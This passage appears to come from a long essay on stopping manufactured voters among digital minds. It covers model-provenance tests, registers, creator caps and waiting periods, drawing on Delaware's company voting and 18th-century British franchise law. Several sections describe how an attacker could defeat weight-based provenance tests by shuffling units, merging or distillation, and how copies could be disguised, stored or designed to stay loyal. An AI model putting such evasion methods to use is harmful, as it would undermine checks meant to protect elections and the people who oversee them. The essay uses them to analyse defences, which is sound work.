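This is impressive for a test that never looks inside a model, but it would barely hinder someone manufacturing voters. If officials missed 10 to 20 percent of altered copies and gave each one a full vote, an attacker would need about 2,000 to 4,000 copies to get 401 past the test. At ten cents each, these would cost $200 to $400. She could save money by running the test herself and discarding the copies it detected. Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the method mainly on models whose makers were not trying to defeat it, and they acknowledge that deliberate disguise could make it less effective.

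Using more prompts revealed more relationships but also produced more false ones, because it turned up resemblances between models with no common ancestor. The choice of control models mattered even more. In the more varied of the two collections, precision fell below 10 percent with only four randomly chosen control models, so more than nine in ten of the reported relationships were wrong. Since separately trained models often make the same mistakes, an election office that relied on answers alone could easily assign unrelated voters to one lineage.

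### Testing descent from stored states

Tests that examine a model's weights are much more accurate. A neural network has many interchangeable units, and training begins by giving them random weights. If developers train two networks separately, the first unit in one has no particular resemblance to the first unit in the other. In a copy, each unit usually still resembles the unit in the same position in the original, even after long further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one network to the most similar unit in the other, then check whether the matched units are in the same positions.

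They tested 21 models, which make 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They detected one model's descent even after it had been fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5 percent of its ancestor's original training budget.

An attacker could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which changes their positions but not how the network behaves. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test to address this. In many language models, each unit does two calculations and multiplies the results. The new test matches units by the first calculation, then by the second, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. Shuffling moves both calculations together, so it does not affect the agreement. The test detected every related pair, and it still worked after Zhu and colleagues replaced individual layers with new ones trained from scratch.

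Accuracy matters because an electorate of 10,000 minds has almost 50 million pairs to compare. If officials accepted any match that had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, they would link about 2.5 million pairs of unrelated voters. But for related models, Zhu and colleagues found probabilities too small for a standard computer number to represent. Officials could therefore set the limit at one in a billion and still catch such copies, with only 0.05 false links expected in the whole electorate.

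This calculation is sound for the first test, where the probabilities are exact if certain assumptions about training hold. It is less certain for the second test, which officials would need against an attacker who shuffles units. Zhu and colleagues checked the second test on 141 unrelated pairs, too few to show how often such pairs would produce a probability as low as one in a billion by chance.

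The greater limitation is that Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from different random weights, even if one learned everything it knows from the other's answers. A mind distilled from another in this way would therefore pass the tests without cheating. Uploaded humans pose a different problem because a scanned brain has no such random starting weights. Perhaps its individual pattern of connections could serve the same purpose, but nobody can check this until uploads exist.

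Voters would also have good reason to object to such tests. Officials would have to read at least part of a digital mind's stored state, which contains her memories, including how she voted. Bostrom and Shulman's inspector, which reports one finding and forgets the rest, might make the tests acceptable if voters could trust it.

### Reconstructing the family tree

Officials can limit a lineage to one vote if they know which minds are related, but to divide that vote fairly among its members, they also need to know which mind came from which. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) try to work this out from the weights alone in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*. They link models whose weights are closest. To tell which model in each linked pair is the parent, they measure how many extreme values the weights include, because this number tends to rise during general training and fall during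 specialized training.

Their main collection had more than 500 models, most of them for processing images. They sorted these into the correct families every time, but they had told the program how many families there were. An election office would not know that number. Within families, they placed between 83 and 100 percent of the links correctly, depending on how developers had fine-tuned the models. In a deeper tree with five levels, accuracy was 79 percent. They also reconstructed the history of five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their only error was identifying version 1.4 as a descendant of version 1.3, when the two were siblings.

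Such an error would move votes within a family but not between families. Suppose Dora makes one copy and later another, halving her weight each time. She should then have 1/4 of a vote, the first copy 1/2 and the second 1/4. If officials think the second copy came from the first, they give Dora 1/2 and the first copy 1/4. The family still has one vote, so outsiders lose nothing, but the first copy loses half her weight.

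Merging makes the history harder to recover. An attacker could blend each copy of herself with a freshly trained model and declare only the fresh model as its parent. Horwitz and colleagues report only a preliminary experiment on merged models. The second test from Zhu and colleagues can help because it can show which parts of a model came from another. They used it to identify the layers of a large model that its developer had reused in a smaller one.

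A newer method looks for all of a model's ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare a model's answers with those of many candidates. If one candidate's answers are closer than chance would explain, they add it to the list of ancestors and test the rest again, stopping when no remaining candidate is that close. In a benchmark drawn from 455 models, they looked for two true ancestors among 50 candidates. They found both in 96 percent of cases, and their lists averaged 2.1 models, so they rarely included an unrelated one.

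The two ancestors in this experiment were successive generations in one line, not two merged parents. The method also depends on having the right candidate ancestors. If a firm kept its original model secret, Qiu and colleagues would have nothing to compare the descendants with. Officials could still compare the descendants' weights with one another, since two models with the same hidden parent are also related.

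### Registering minds when they are created

A state could require creators to register each digital mind when they make it, rather than reconstructing its descent afterwards. The entry would name the creator, the minds whose stored states went into the new one, and the date. Many digital minds might want such a record themselves. Hanson expects ems to value reliable records of their copy history.

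Voluntary records are a poor substitute. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 60 percent of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the available information to map family relationships among 1.86 million models. One tree, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members in five generations. Documentation tended to get worse from parent to child, with a model's page on average about half as long as its parent's. Many developers also released models under looser licenses than the parent's, sometimes apparently in breach of its terms.

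Even complete descriptions can mislead. Laufer and colleagues compared the information attached to models and found that siblings looked more alike than parents and children, because developers tend to change the same things. But when Horwitz and colleagues compared the weights of three siblings with nearly identical training, each was closer to the parent than to the other siblings. An official who judged descent by descriptions could therefore mistake a sibling for a parent.

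Making registration compulsory would fill the gaps but give people a stronger reason to lie. If unregistered minds cannot vote, a dishonest creator gains nothing by leaving a copy off the register and would instead enter it as a new mind trained from scratch. To make this harder, officials could ask for states saved at several points during training, then rerun a short stretch from one state to see whether it produces the next. They could also ask the owner of the hardware to confirm that the training took place, though this offers no protection when a firm trains minds on its own machines.

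The officials who keep the register could also falsify it. Under Dearnaley's rule, outsiders could detect invented lineages by comparing the number of registered lineages with birth and citizenship records. No such outside count exists for AIs without human originals. Officials could publish a code computed from each mind's stored state, in a log that nobody could change unnoticed. This would stop them from rewriting old entries, but it would not expose entries that were false from the start. Asking the minds would not help much, because an altered copy may sincerely believe she was trained from scratch.

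Registers and provenance tests are more useful together. Suppose an attacker registers 401 altered copies as new minds. Officials examine a random 1 percent of entries and detect 80 percent of the false ones among them. Each copy then has a 0.8 percent chance of exposure, and the chance that all 401 escape is 0.992⁴⁰¹, or about 4 percent. One discovery would justify examining every other mind from the same creator. A test that misses a fifth of copies is too unreliable for deciding who may vote, but it can make large-scale lying risky, unless the attacker has designed her copies to pass it.

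The register would still have gaps. Minds created before it opened would have no entry, and attackers would try to pass off new copies as old ones. Minds from abroad would bring records made by foreign governments or firms. Hanson thinks regulating copying worldwide would take strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. A register that covered every source of voters would face much the same problem.

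### Shares that never change

Even with perfect records, a lineage rule would make voting weight depend more and more on the distant past. Suppose the majority's 5,200 members never copy themselves, while each of the minority's 4,800 members becomes a family of 100. If every family keeps its founder's opinion, 5,200 minds outvote 480,000. The rule should produce this result the day after the copying, but the result is much harder to defend a century later, when the descendants have lived separate lives and may have little in common with their founders or one another.

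Hanson says it isn't clear whether an em's identity would fade gradually or change abruptly as copies grow apart. A lineage rule avoids the question by treating a thousand-year-old branch the same as a copy made this morning. Digital minds could still win elections by persuading others, but a lineage could never gain voting weight by growing, whereas each human child would add a vote.

Uploading would have the opposite effect on the balance between humans and digital minds if uploads rarely died. Suppose a town always has 10,000 living human voters, each of whom votes for 60 years and then uploads instead of dying. After 60 years, the town has as many uploaded voters as living ones. After 600 years, it has 100,000 uploaded voters, and the living humans have only one eleventh of the votes, even though nobody has manufactured any voters and each lineage has one vote.

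Within a lineage, the order of copying would also continue to affect voting weight long after anyone had a reason to care about it. If Dora's first copy never copied herself, she would still have half a vote centuries later, while Dora might share the other half with 1,000 minds descended from her later copies. If the first copy changed her vote on a tax, the result would shift as much as if Dora and the 1,000 others all changed theirs.

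## Capping the voters each creator may add

A cap avoids these permanent fractions because every new voter it admits gets a full vote, and the law limits only how many voters one creator may add. But creators can still gain a little influence. Under a cap of five, a digital mind who makes five like-minded copies has as much effect on an election as six people. In the electorate of 10,000, her side would grow from 4,800 to 4,805 and still lose.

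### Limiting minds or limiting voters

Shulman and Bostrom ask what would happen if humans could reproduce as easily as software. They imagine people who can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. Some would have far more children than they could support, and welfare systems would soon go bankrupt, so societies would probably restrict how fast anyone could reproduce. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or the state might issue a fixed quota of permits. Shulman and Bostrom extend these rules to digital minds by the same reasoning they use for vote division.

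Permits and bonds of this kind limit how many minds exist. A law could instead let people create as many minds as they liked but allow only five from each creator to vote. This would interfere less with reproduction and be easier to enforce. Officials could check the creator's record when a new mind applied to vote, whereas a limit on creation would require them to look for undeclared minds on private hardware.

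But a cap on the voters each creator may add would leave many people without a vote. If someone made 1,000 copies under a cap of five, 995 of them could not vote, even though they had broken no law. All 1,000 would still count in a census and could still claim welfare payments.

The law would also have to say which five may vote. If the creator chose, she could interview all 1,000 and pick the most loyal. Choosing the oldest five would prevent this, but copies that start running at the same moment are all the same age. A lottery would give the creator the least control, though each copy would have only a 0.5 percent chance of a vote.

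A bond raises the price of each new mind. If creators had to deposit $10,000 per copy, the 401 copies the minority needs would require $4.01 million instead of $40.10. But the attacker might get most of this back. If the state returned the deposits after a year because the copies could support themselves, she would lose only the interest, or $200,500 at 5 percent.

The bond might also be much smaller. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Each digital mind would then use 1/120 as much energy as a human, so a bond to cover the energy of 401 copies would be no larger than one for three or four human babies. A bond based on need would thus protect an election less as digital minds became cheaper to run.

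Unlike bonds and individual caps, permits can limit the total number of new voters. If the state issued 100 permits a year, the minority would need five years to overcome a lead of 400 even if it got all of them, however many creators cooperated. The difficulty is deciding who gets the permits. An auction would favor the rich. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but an attacker could pay people to enter who had no interest in creating anyone, and then use any permits they won.

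### Yearly rates and lifetime limits

Schwitzgebel considers allowing each AI person to divide only once a year, which would make it harder to create voters just before an election. He points out that the AI population could still double every year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 voters are digital, each of them and each of their copies divides in two every year, and nobody dies. If the number of humans stays at 9,000, after ten years there are 1,024,000 digital voters, and the human share of the votes has fallen from 90 percent to less than 1 percent.

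A yearly limit would not protect the majority in the short term either. If 401 members of the minority each divided once, their side would win this year's election. A digital mind helped only by her own descendants would need nine years to do the same. The state would also have to cancel unused allowances at the end of each year. Otherwise, 41 minds who had saved theirs for a decade could add 410 voters in one day.

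Schwitzgebel notes that human populations grow more slowly because pregnancy is a burden, babies take a lot of expensive work, and children cannot have babies of their own for at least 15 to 20 years. He suggests imposing humanlike burdens and delays on AI reproduction, though he admits that AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive. He also cites an unpublished manuscript by the philosopher Luke Roelofs on limiting the reproduction rights of AI persons. Schwitzgebel has written a reply to it, also unpublished.

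A lifetime limit can allow even faster growth than a yearly one. Suppose each mind may add two voters in its lifetime, and those voters may each add two more. After ten generations, the first creator and her descendants number 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024, or 2,047 minds. Eight generations are enough to produce the 401 extra voters the minority needs. Copies start out as adults, so a generation can be short. If making a copy takes ten seconds, eight generations take less than three minutes.

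Even a limit of one new voter per creator would fail. The attacker could copy herself once, her copy could do the same, and so on, until there were 401 new voters after about 67 minutes.

### Charging descendants to the first creator

To stop this growth, the law must count every descendant against the first creator's cap. If her cap is five, she may add five voters herself, or add one who adds the other four. In the electorate with 1,000 digital minds and 9,000 humans, the digital minds and their descendants could then never number more than 6,000 voters.

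The first creator might use all five places, leaving none for her copies' own children. A fairer version would divide the remaining allowance the way vote division divides a vote. After making one copy, the creator would have four places left and could give two to the copy, so each could then add two voters.

Even so, the allowance would eventually run out, and a mind born centuries later could never have a child who voted. The state could give descendants new allowances after some decades, but the number of voters would then grow again.

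Counting descendants against a creator's cap requires reliable records of descent. If officials missed a link, it would do more damage under a cap than under a lineage rule, because the undetected copy would get her own allowance as well as a vote. Under a cap of five, 67 such copies could each openly add five voters, for a total of 402 votes, enough to overturn the majority.

The records must also show who made each mind, since the maker may not be the person whose stored state went into it. If a thief copied someone else five times, a provenance test would trace the copies to the victim. Counting the copies against her allowance would use it up and leave the thief free to make more.

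In return, a cap is very hard to evade through superficial variation. If an attacker gives each copy different hobbies and memories, each one still counts toward her cap. So does a new mind that she trains from scratch to imitate her, although training one could get around a lineage rule. Officials also don't have to draw a line on Schwitzgebel's continuum between duplicating a mind and raising a child, because they count every mind that the same creator adds.

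### How many people must cooperate

An attacker who cannot disguise her copies can still spread them among several creators. Under a cap of five, the minority needs 81 creators to overcome a lead of 400. Together they can add 405 voters and win by 5,205 to 5,200. These 81 are less than 2 percent of the minority, and at ten cents a copy each spends 50 cents. They have not broken the law if they create the copies because they want their side to win.

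A cap therefore works much better against one rich person than against a political movement. A party could ask all its supporters to use their full allowances, and its opponents would have to respond. If a tenth of the majority added five voters each, the majority would have 7,800 votes. The minority would win if more than an eighth of its members also added five each. The result would depend partly on which party was better at persuading people to make copies.

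An attacker without enough willing supporters could pay straw creators. Suppose she offers 81 people $100 each to register five of her copies as their own. The payments and the copies together would cost her $8,140.50, or about $20 per vote. The price might be quite low, because people who never intended to create anyone would give up nothing they wanted.

An attacker would get more for her money from straw creators than from bribed voters. To win by bribery, she would have to persuade 201 members of the majority to switch sides, and the secret ballot would prevent her from checking that they had. A straw creator brings five votes instead of one, and the attacker can check the register to confirm that the copies are on it. She can also recruit from the majority, since straw creators do not have to change their own votes.

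Lowering the cap forces the attacker to involve more people, which increases the risk that someone will expose the scheme. The table below assumes each straw creator has an independent 5 percent chance of exposure.

| Voters each creator may add | Creators needed to add 401 voters | Chance that nobody is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 401 | Less than 0.001% |
| 2 | 201 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 81 | 1.6% |
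| 10 | 41 | 12% |
| 50 | 9 | 63% |

A cap of five might therefore deter a conspiracy if officials could investigate creators and the penalties were severe. Officials would have to catch the straw creators before the election, because the secret ballot would prevent them from subtracting the copies' votes afterwards. Their only remedy then might be to hold the election again. Investigations and penalties would not deter 81 sincere supporters, who would have nothing to hide.

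### Company votes in Delaware

Some towns in the US state of Delaware already let people vote through companies they have created. Newark did so in a referendum on June 19, 2018, about borrowing $27.6 million for a stormwater pond and other projects. Shannon (2019) explains in *Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter* that the city's charter gave one vote to each company that owned property there, however many properties it owned. But someone who represented several companies could vote once for each. Developers often set up a separate limited liability company (LLC) for every project to protect themselves from lawsuits, so many of them had extra votes.

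The general counsel of the developer Lang Development Group cast 31 ballots. Representatives of five other property businesses cast 13, 9, 8, 8 and 5, for a total of 74 votes from the six businesses. These votes did not affect the result because all four questions on the ballot passed by wide margins. Delaware Public Media's *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections* confirms the figure of 31, but describes the voter as a property manager.

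According to the same report, a bill introduced in response would have allowed someone who represented several LLCs to vote only once. By itself, the rule would have been easy to evade, because a developer with 31 companies could send 31 employees. Representatives other than the owner had already cast three of the 13 ballots from one of the other businesses.

The city council asked the state for a simpler solution: giving the vote only to "natural persons." A councilman who asked what that meant was told it was a real person with a heartbeat, as Baker (2019) reports in *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections*. The state approved the change in July 2019. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend the Charter of the City of Newark* defines a natural person as a human being and gives each one a single vote, no matter how many parcels of land they own.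 It also requires non-resident owners to be US citizens, after a critic pointed out that the original proposal would let foreign owners vote.

Other towns kept company votes. In an undated report, AP counted at least four that allowed them in municipal elections, while others allowed them only in special votes such as referendums. Fenwick Island, population 401, is one town that allows them. According to the complaint in a lawsuit against the town, summarized in Saul Ewing's *Delaware Court Upholds Longstanding Tradition of Corporate Voting in Municipal Elections*, companies and other entities made up about 12 percent of its registered voters and cast 109 ballots in 2024. Delaware Public Media's *Measures on elections and voting that did* (2026) reports that they cast nearly a quarter of that year's votes.

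The ACLU of Delaware, a civil liberties group, brought the lawsuit, and Judge Craig Karsnitz dismissed it in May 2026. He reasoned that each human voter gets one vote, "no more or no less" than each entity, as quoted in WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’*. He admitted that the practice might bring to mind HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town, according to Bloomberg Government's *Science Fiction Come to Life?*. The state's Supreme Court heard the appeal on September 23, and the ACLU was then waiting for a ruling. Fenwick Island's next election is in August 2027.

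Giving every registered voter an equal vote does little to protect residents if outsiders can easily create more voters. Delaware has over 2 million business entities, about twice its human population. Even a rule that stopped one person from voting through several companies might not be enough. Virginia Law Weekly's *ACLU Sues Over Corporate Voting Rights* describes a hypothetical property owned by 20 or even 100 LLCs, each controlled by a different non-resident. Each of these people might then vote in Fenwick Island, just as 81 cooperating creators could each add five voters under a cap of five.

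The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 430* (2026) would end company votes throughout the state by amending the state constitution so that only natural persons could vote in any election. It passed on June 30, but the next General Assembly must pass it again. During the debate, Senator Brian Pettyjohn objected that owners who live elsewhere and hold property through an LLC would pay local taxes without a vote.

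This solution suits companies because the people behind them are humans who can vote where they live, but a digital mind has no other voter to represent her. If courts defined a natural person as Newark's charter does, the amendment would exclude every digital mind, as personhood credentials would.

### Firms, partners and foreign creators

A society that wanted digital minds to vote would have to decide how many voters a firm may add. If each company could add five, an attacker could set up 81 subsidiaries and add 405 voters. Assuming each subsidiary cost $200 to register, she would pay $16,200, and she would not have to trust other people to create voters for her.

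The law could instead count new minds against the allowances of the people who control the firm. This would have treated Newark's 31 companies as one creator, but the rule is harder to apply to a firm with many owners. If officials divided the new minds among 100 equal shareholders, the firm could add 500 voters and use up the allowances of people who had never agreed to create anyone. Requiring each shareholder's consent would prevent this, though a firm could still pay them to consent.

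A cap of five per firm would also leave hardly any digital minds able to vote if a few firms made most of them, as a few firms now make the leading AI systems. The law might avoid this by treating the customer who orders a mind as its creator. But a firm could then give the same political views to a million minds and sell one to each of a million customers, none of whom would exceed the cap. To prevent this, officials would have to count each mind against the cap of whoever chose its views, and it might be hard to establish who that was.

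Joint creation needs its own rule, because two adult AIs may have a child together, as Schwitzgebel's characters Shriya and Alaleh do. Officials must not treat each partnership as a new creator. Thirteen people can form 78 pairs, and if every pair and every individual had an allowance of five, they could add 455 voters and overturn the majority. Without the allowances for pairs, that would take 81 people. A provision in Justia's *2025 Delaware Code* (2025) prevents a similar multiplication of votes by giving jointly owned real estate only one vote.

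The simplest answer is to count each child as half a child against each parent's cap. Two parents, each with a cap of five, could then have ten voting children together, the same number as if they had created them separately. This would also make it easier to apply the cap to humans, since very few couples have more than ten children. If each child counted in full against both parents' caps, a human couple's sixth child could never vote.

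Foreign creators are the hardest to check. A government trying to influence another country's elections could make 405 minds, invent 81 creators for them, and send them abroad with official-looking documents. The receiving country could count each arrival against a resident sponsor's cap, but the foreign government could pay sponsors as easily as it could pay straw creators. A yearly quota on how many foreign digital minds may become voters would limit the damage even if officials didn't know who had made them, though genuine migrants would have to compete with manufactured voters for places.

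## Waiting periods and maturity requirements

Under a waiting period, every new mind waits equally long whoever made it, so a foreign government gains nothing by inventing 81 creators, as it could to get around a cap. Officials need to know only when each mind began to exist. If the law makes new minds wait seven years, the digital mind in the minority can still make 1,000 copies of herself the week before the election, but none of them can vote, and the majority wins by 5,200 to 4,800.

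Human childhood is also a waiting period for the vote. Over eighteen years, a child learns to judge for herself and grows into someone different from her parents. A copy of an adult can judge as well as the original from her first minute, and she may never become very different from the original. A law for digital minds therefore has to specify whether a copy must wait a set time, show that she can judge for herself, or become different enough from the original before she can vote.

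### Delay, competence and divergence

A fixed delay gives a new mind the vote a set time after her creation. A competence test gives it to her once she shows that she can understand and weigh political choices. A divergence requirement gives it to her once she differs enough from her original.

These rules can treat the same mind very differently. A day-old copy of an adult citizen would pass the competence test but fail the divergence requirement, and she would have to wait nearly seven more years under the waiting period. An infant AI whose parents designed her together has no original to diverge from, but she might fail the competence test for years.

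The discussion under *Ideas wanted* shows how easily people confuse waiting periods with divergence requirements. One commenter suggested giving copies the vote after a moderate period because they would have diverged by then. Another compared this to childhood, since parents may teach children their values but the children cannot vote for 18 years. Someone objected that uploads could be designed not to diverge, and that evolutionary pressure would favor such designs. A reply defended the delay because it would at least stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging again right after it.

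A waiting period keeps last-minute copies from voting in the coming election, but it can't make them less loyal to the group they support. If 401 copies are still loyal to the minority after seven years, the minority wins the first election in which the copies can vote.

Schwitzgebel doubts that any length of delay would be satisfactory. Eighteen years seems excessive to him if the new minds are already mature adults. He suggests seven years as more moderate, since immigrants typically wait about that long to apply for citizenship, but he thinks it could still lead to political chaos after a few election cycles. The wealthy AI in his example, who makes a million duplicates before the November elections, would only have to make them earlier.

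### What the wait costs an attacker

A delay raises the price of a vote because the attacker has to keep each copy running until she can use it. If a copy costs *c* to make and *r* a year to run, and the delay is *T* years, each vote costs

*c* + *rT*

Suppose a copy costs $1 to make and $100 a year to run, and the minority needs 401 votes. With no delay, the votes would cost $401, plus about 27 cents per copy to run them on election day. A seven-year delay would raise the cost to $701 per vote, or $281,101 in total. An eighteen-year delay would raise the total to $722,201.

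This would deter most individuals, but not a billionaire. On the same assumptions, Schwitzgebel's million duplicates would cost $701 million. The attacker also pays for the wait only once. If elections are annual, a copy's first vote costs $701 and each later one another $100, so 20 votes average about $130 each.

The wait also makes the attack riskier. The attacker must decide seven years in advance how many copies to make, before she knows how close the election will be, and some copies may change their minds. Each copy who joins the other side cancels out a loyal copy's vote. If a fifth of the copies defect, the attacker needs 667 of them, which cost $467,567. If two fifths defect, she needs 2,001, which cost about $1.4 million, and if half defect, no number is enough.

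An attacker can avoid much of this expense by storing the copies without running them, or by having them work to pay for their own hardware. The following table shows what 401 votes would then cost.

| How the copies spend the seven years | Cost per vote | Cost of 401 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Running at the attacker's expense | $701 | $281,101 |
| Working and earning $90 a year each | $71 | $28,471 |
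| In storage at ten cents a year each | $1.70 | $681.70 |
| Working and earning $100 a year each | $1 | $401 |

Storage also helps the attacker by removing the risk of defection. A copy who has been switched off for seven years wakes up with the opinions she had on the day she was made. The law could count only the time a mind spends running, but officials would then have to check how long each mind had run, perhaps on a machine the attacker controls, and that is much harder than establishing a date of creation.

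Copies who work would be harder to object to. If each earned $150 a year and gave the attacker the surplus, the attacker would end the seven years with 401 votes and a profit of $139,949. The law could hardly stop new minds from earning a living, since honest ones need the money too. A delay therefore costs an attacker most when digital minds earn too little to support themselves, and it may cost her nothing when they are productive enough that people would create them in large numbers anyway.

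Other people might also pay for the wait. If the state gave every new mind a basic income of $100 a year, taxpayers would maintain the attacker's copies until they could vote.

Copies who support themselves no longer depend on the attacker, and after years of working among other people they may not want what she wants. She would have to trust that their political loyalties would last, or design the copies so that they did.

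### Clock time and subjective time

So far, a year has meant a calendar year. But a digital mind can run faster or slower than a human brain, so it may experience a calendar year as a century or an afternoon. Schwitzgebel asks what should happen to minds that run at a tenth or a hundredth of human speed, or at ten or a hundred times human speed, and to those that can pause or change speed at will. A law on waiting periods would have to specify how to treat these minds.

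If the law counts subjective time, meaning time as the new mind experiences it, the attacker hardly has to wait. A mind who runs 1,000 times faster than a human completes seven subjective years in about 61 hours, so copies made on a Monday morning could be on the voter roll by Wednesday night.

The attacker would still have to pay for those seven subjective years. If Hanson is right that the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, 61 hours at 1,000 times human speed costs the same $700 as seven years at human speed. She would pay $281,101 whether she took seven years or three days, so a waiting period counted in subjective time acts as a fee and gives the majority no warning.

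Counting calendar time has the opposite effect. The attacker must wait seven years, but she can run her copies at a thousandth of human speed, so they experience less than three days and cost 70 cents each to run. Her 401 votes cost $681.70 in total, the same as if she had put the copies in storage.

A law could require both seven calendar years and seven subjective years. The attacker would then have to plan ahead and pay the full $701 per vote, unless her copies earned money. But the rule would be hard on honest minds who do not run at human speed. A mind running at a tenth of human speed, perhaps because she could afford no more, would wait 70 years to vote, and one running at 1,000 times human speed would experience 7,000 years before her first vote.

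If subjective time counts toward a waiting period, it might also count toward the weight of a vote. A commenter under *Ideas wanted* asked whether an upload who runs ten times faster should have ten times the voting power, since she would experience a politician's four-year term as 40 years. Weighting votes this way would favor anyone who can afford faster hardware, though another commenter doubted that speed would be the cheapest way to buy influence.

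If votes were weighted by speed, a digital mind already on the roll could gain extra votes without making copies or waiting. She could run at 402 times human speed on election day and add 401 votes to her side. If running a mind at human speed costs $100 a year, this would cost about $110 for the day. Officials could prevent such a one-day purchase by weighting votes by each voter's average speed over the previous four years, which would raise the price of the same 401 votes to $160,400. But this would require the intrusive monitoring that Hanson expects.

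Weighting votes by speed makes more sense when the aim is accuracy. *Seeking socio-econo-political organizing methods*, a forum post about how one upload's copies could pool their predictions, lists "One subjective year, one vote" as an option. Under this rule, a copy who runs twice as fast gets twice as many votes. She has had twice as long to think about the question, so her prediction may be better. But in an election, having more time to think does not obviously entitle someone to more power over other voters.

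### Later growth and stockpiled voters

A delay does not limit how many new voters there will eventually be. If *N*(*t*) is the number of digital minds in year *t* and nobody dies, the number who can vote under a seven-year delay is *N*(*t* − 7). On a graph, this is the same curve moved seven years to the right.

In the earlier example, the electorate has 9,000 humans and 1,000 digital minds who each divide in two once a year. Without a waiting period, digital voters outnumber humans in the fourth year. A seven-year waiting period postpones this to the eleventh.

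In the meantime, most digital minds have no vote. After ten years, only 8,000 of the 1,024,000 digital minds can vote, and about half of the rest were created in the last year. Humans still have a majority of the votes, but they will lose it within a year.

The number of digital voters would grow more slowly only if new minds were created more slowly. If new minds also had to wait seven years before dividing, digital voters would not outnumber humans until the fifteenth year, and their numbers would eventually grow by about 26 percent a year instead of doubling.

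A delay also eventually stops working against an attacker who keeps making copies. If she makes 100 every year, she gets no voters for seven years and then 100 new ones a year for as long as she continues. A political party, which expects to contest elections for decades, could treat this as an ordinary expense. Its rivals would probably do the same, and they would all spend money on copies whose votes mostly canceled out.

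A more flexible attacker would stockpile minds without settled political views. She could make 401 of them, register them, store them until they had completed the seven-year wait, and give them opinions the night before the election. She would not have to predict which issues would matter or which candidate she would favor. She might also buy minds who had already waited and overwrite them with copies of herself.

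To prevent this, the law would have to restart the waiting period when someone replaced a large enough part of a mind, but not after every change, because people change whenever they learn something. Officials would again have to judge how different two minds were, which a fixed delay was supposed to make unnecessary.

Without such late changes, an attacker can't get around a fixed delay by making copies superficially different. New hobbies and altered memories may make a copy look like a stranger, but every mind created on the same day has to wait just as long. Officials therefore don't need to test where a mind came from or measure how similar it is to others. An attacker has more to gain from falsifying the creation date, for instance by passing off a new copy as a mind made ten years earlier.

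A waiting period also gives everyone else a warning. If the register shows that 401 minds from the same creator will get the vote on the same day in seven years, her opponents can investigate where the minds came from or try to persuade them. They could also lengthen the delay shortly before it ended. A majority with that power could keep all new voters waiting indefinitely, including honest ones.

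### Waiting periods in eighteenth-century Britain

Legislators have used waiting periods against manufactured voters for more than 300 years. In English county elections, anyone who owned freehold land worth forty shillings a year could vote. A landowner could therefore divide an estate into many small plots and transfer them to friends or employees, who voted as he wished and returned the land afterwards. Voting was public, so he could check that they had obeyed.

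Parliament first tried to ban the practice. The *Parliamentary Elections Act 1695* voided any transfer of property made "in order to multiply Voices" and allowed only one vote for each house or tenement. The ban evidently failed, since Parliament complained in a statute of 1711, which received royal assent in May 1712, that people had continued to create votes by fraud.

The 1711 statute added a requirement that a voter have received the income from his land, or been entitled to it, for a year before the election. Parliament exempted land that came by inheritance or marriage, or with a church post or other office, presumably because a landowner could not easily arrange these for dozens of people at short notice. Anyone who made a fraudulent transfer, or voted on the strength of one, owed £40 to whoever sued him.

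The statute also canceled any secret agreement to return the land, so a landowner who gave a friend a plot in order to gain a vote risked losing the plot. A law on digital minds could likewise cancel any debt or contract that bound new minds to their creator. The attacker would then have to maintain her copies for seven years, knowing that they could leave with everything she had given them.

These measures did not end the practice, and Parliament legislated again in 1745. According to Surrey County Council's *The parliamentary franchise before 1918*, the County Elections Act of that year required voters to have possessed their freehold for twelve months. Landowners could satisfy such a rule by dividing their estates early, and nominal owners remained common until Parliament restricted the splitting of property itself, in 1867 for towns and in 1884 for counties. Nominal owners already on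 the roll still kept their votes for life.

Towns had a different weakness. In the city of Durham, the voters were the freemen, and men usually became freemen by apprenticeship to a trade or as the sons of freemen. Wikipedia's *City of Durham (UK Parliament constituency)* explains that the city's common council could also create honorary freemen. A small group of officials could therefore add voters at will, much as anyone with a computer could by copying digital voters.

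The council used this power to influence a parliamentary election between John Lambton and Ralph Gowland. *The poll at the election of a member to serve in Parliament*, the printed record of how people voted, dates the polling to December 7–12, 1761. Existing freemen petitioned against the result, and the declared winner lost his seat.

Parliament responded in 1763 with *An act to prevent occasional freemen from voting at elections*, often called the Durham Act. Freemen could vote only if they had received their status at least twelve months before the election. Anyone who voted too early owed £100 to whoever sued him, and his vote was void. The act exempted men who became freemen by birth, marriage or apprenticeship, and it did not apply to London or Norwich.

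Much of the act deals with false dates. An official who backdated a freeman's admission owed £500, five times the penalty for the illegal vote. A candidate, his agent or any two freemen could pay a shilling to inspect the admission records before an election and for a month after it. A waiting period for digital minds would need similar safeguards, because it depends on an accurate record of when each voter's wait began.

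The act remained law until 1918. It would have excluded any honorary freemen created in the last weeks before the Durham poll, but it did not limit how many a council could create a year ahead. General elections had to take place at least every seven years, so a council that wanted extra supporters to vote in the next one could usually create the freemen in time.

The East India Company, which by then ruled large parts of India, had similar trouble with its shareholders. Anyone who owned at least £500 of the company's stock could vote at its meetings (Bowen, 1991, *The 'Little Parliament'*), even if they had bought it an hour earlier. Someone with £50,000 of stock had only one vote, but could get 100 by lending £500 of it to each of 99 friends.

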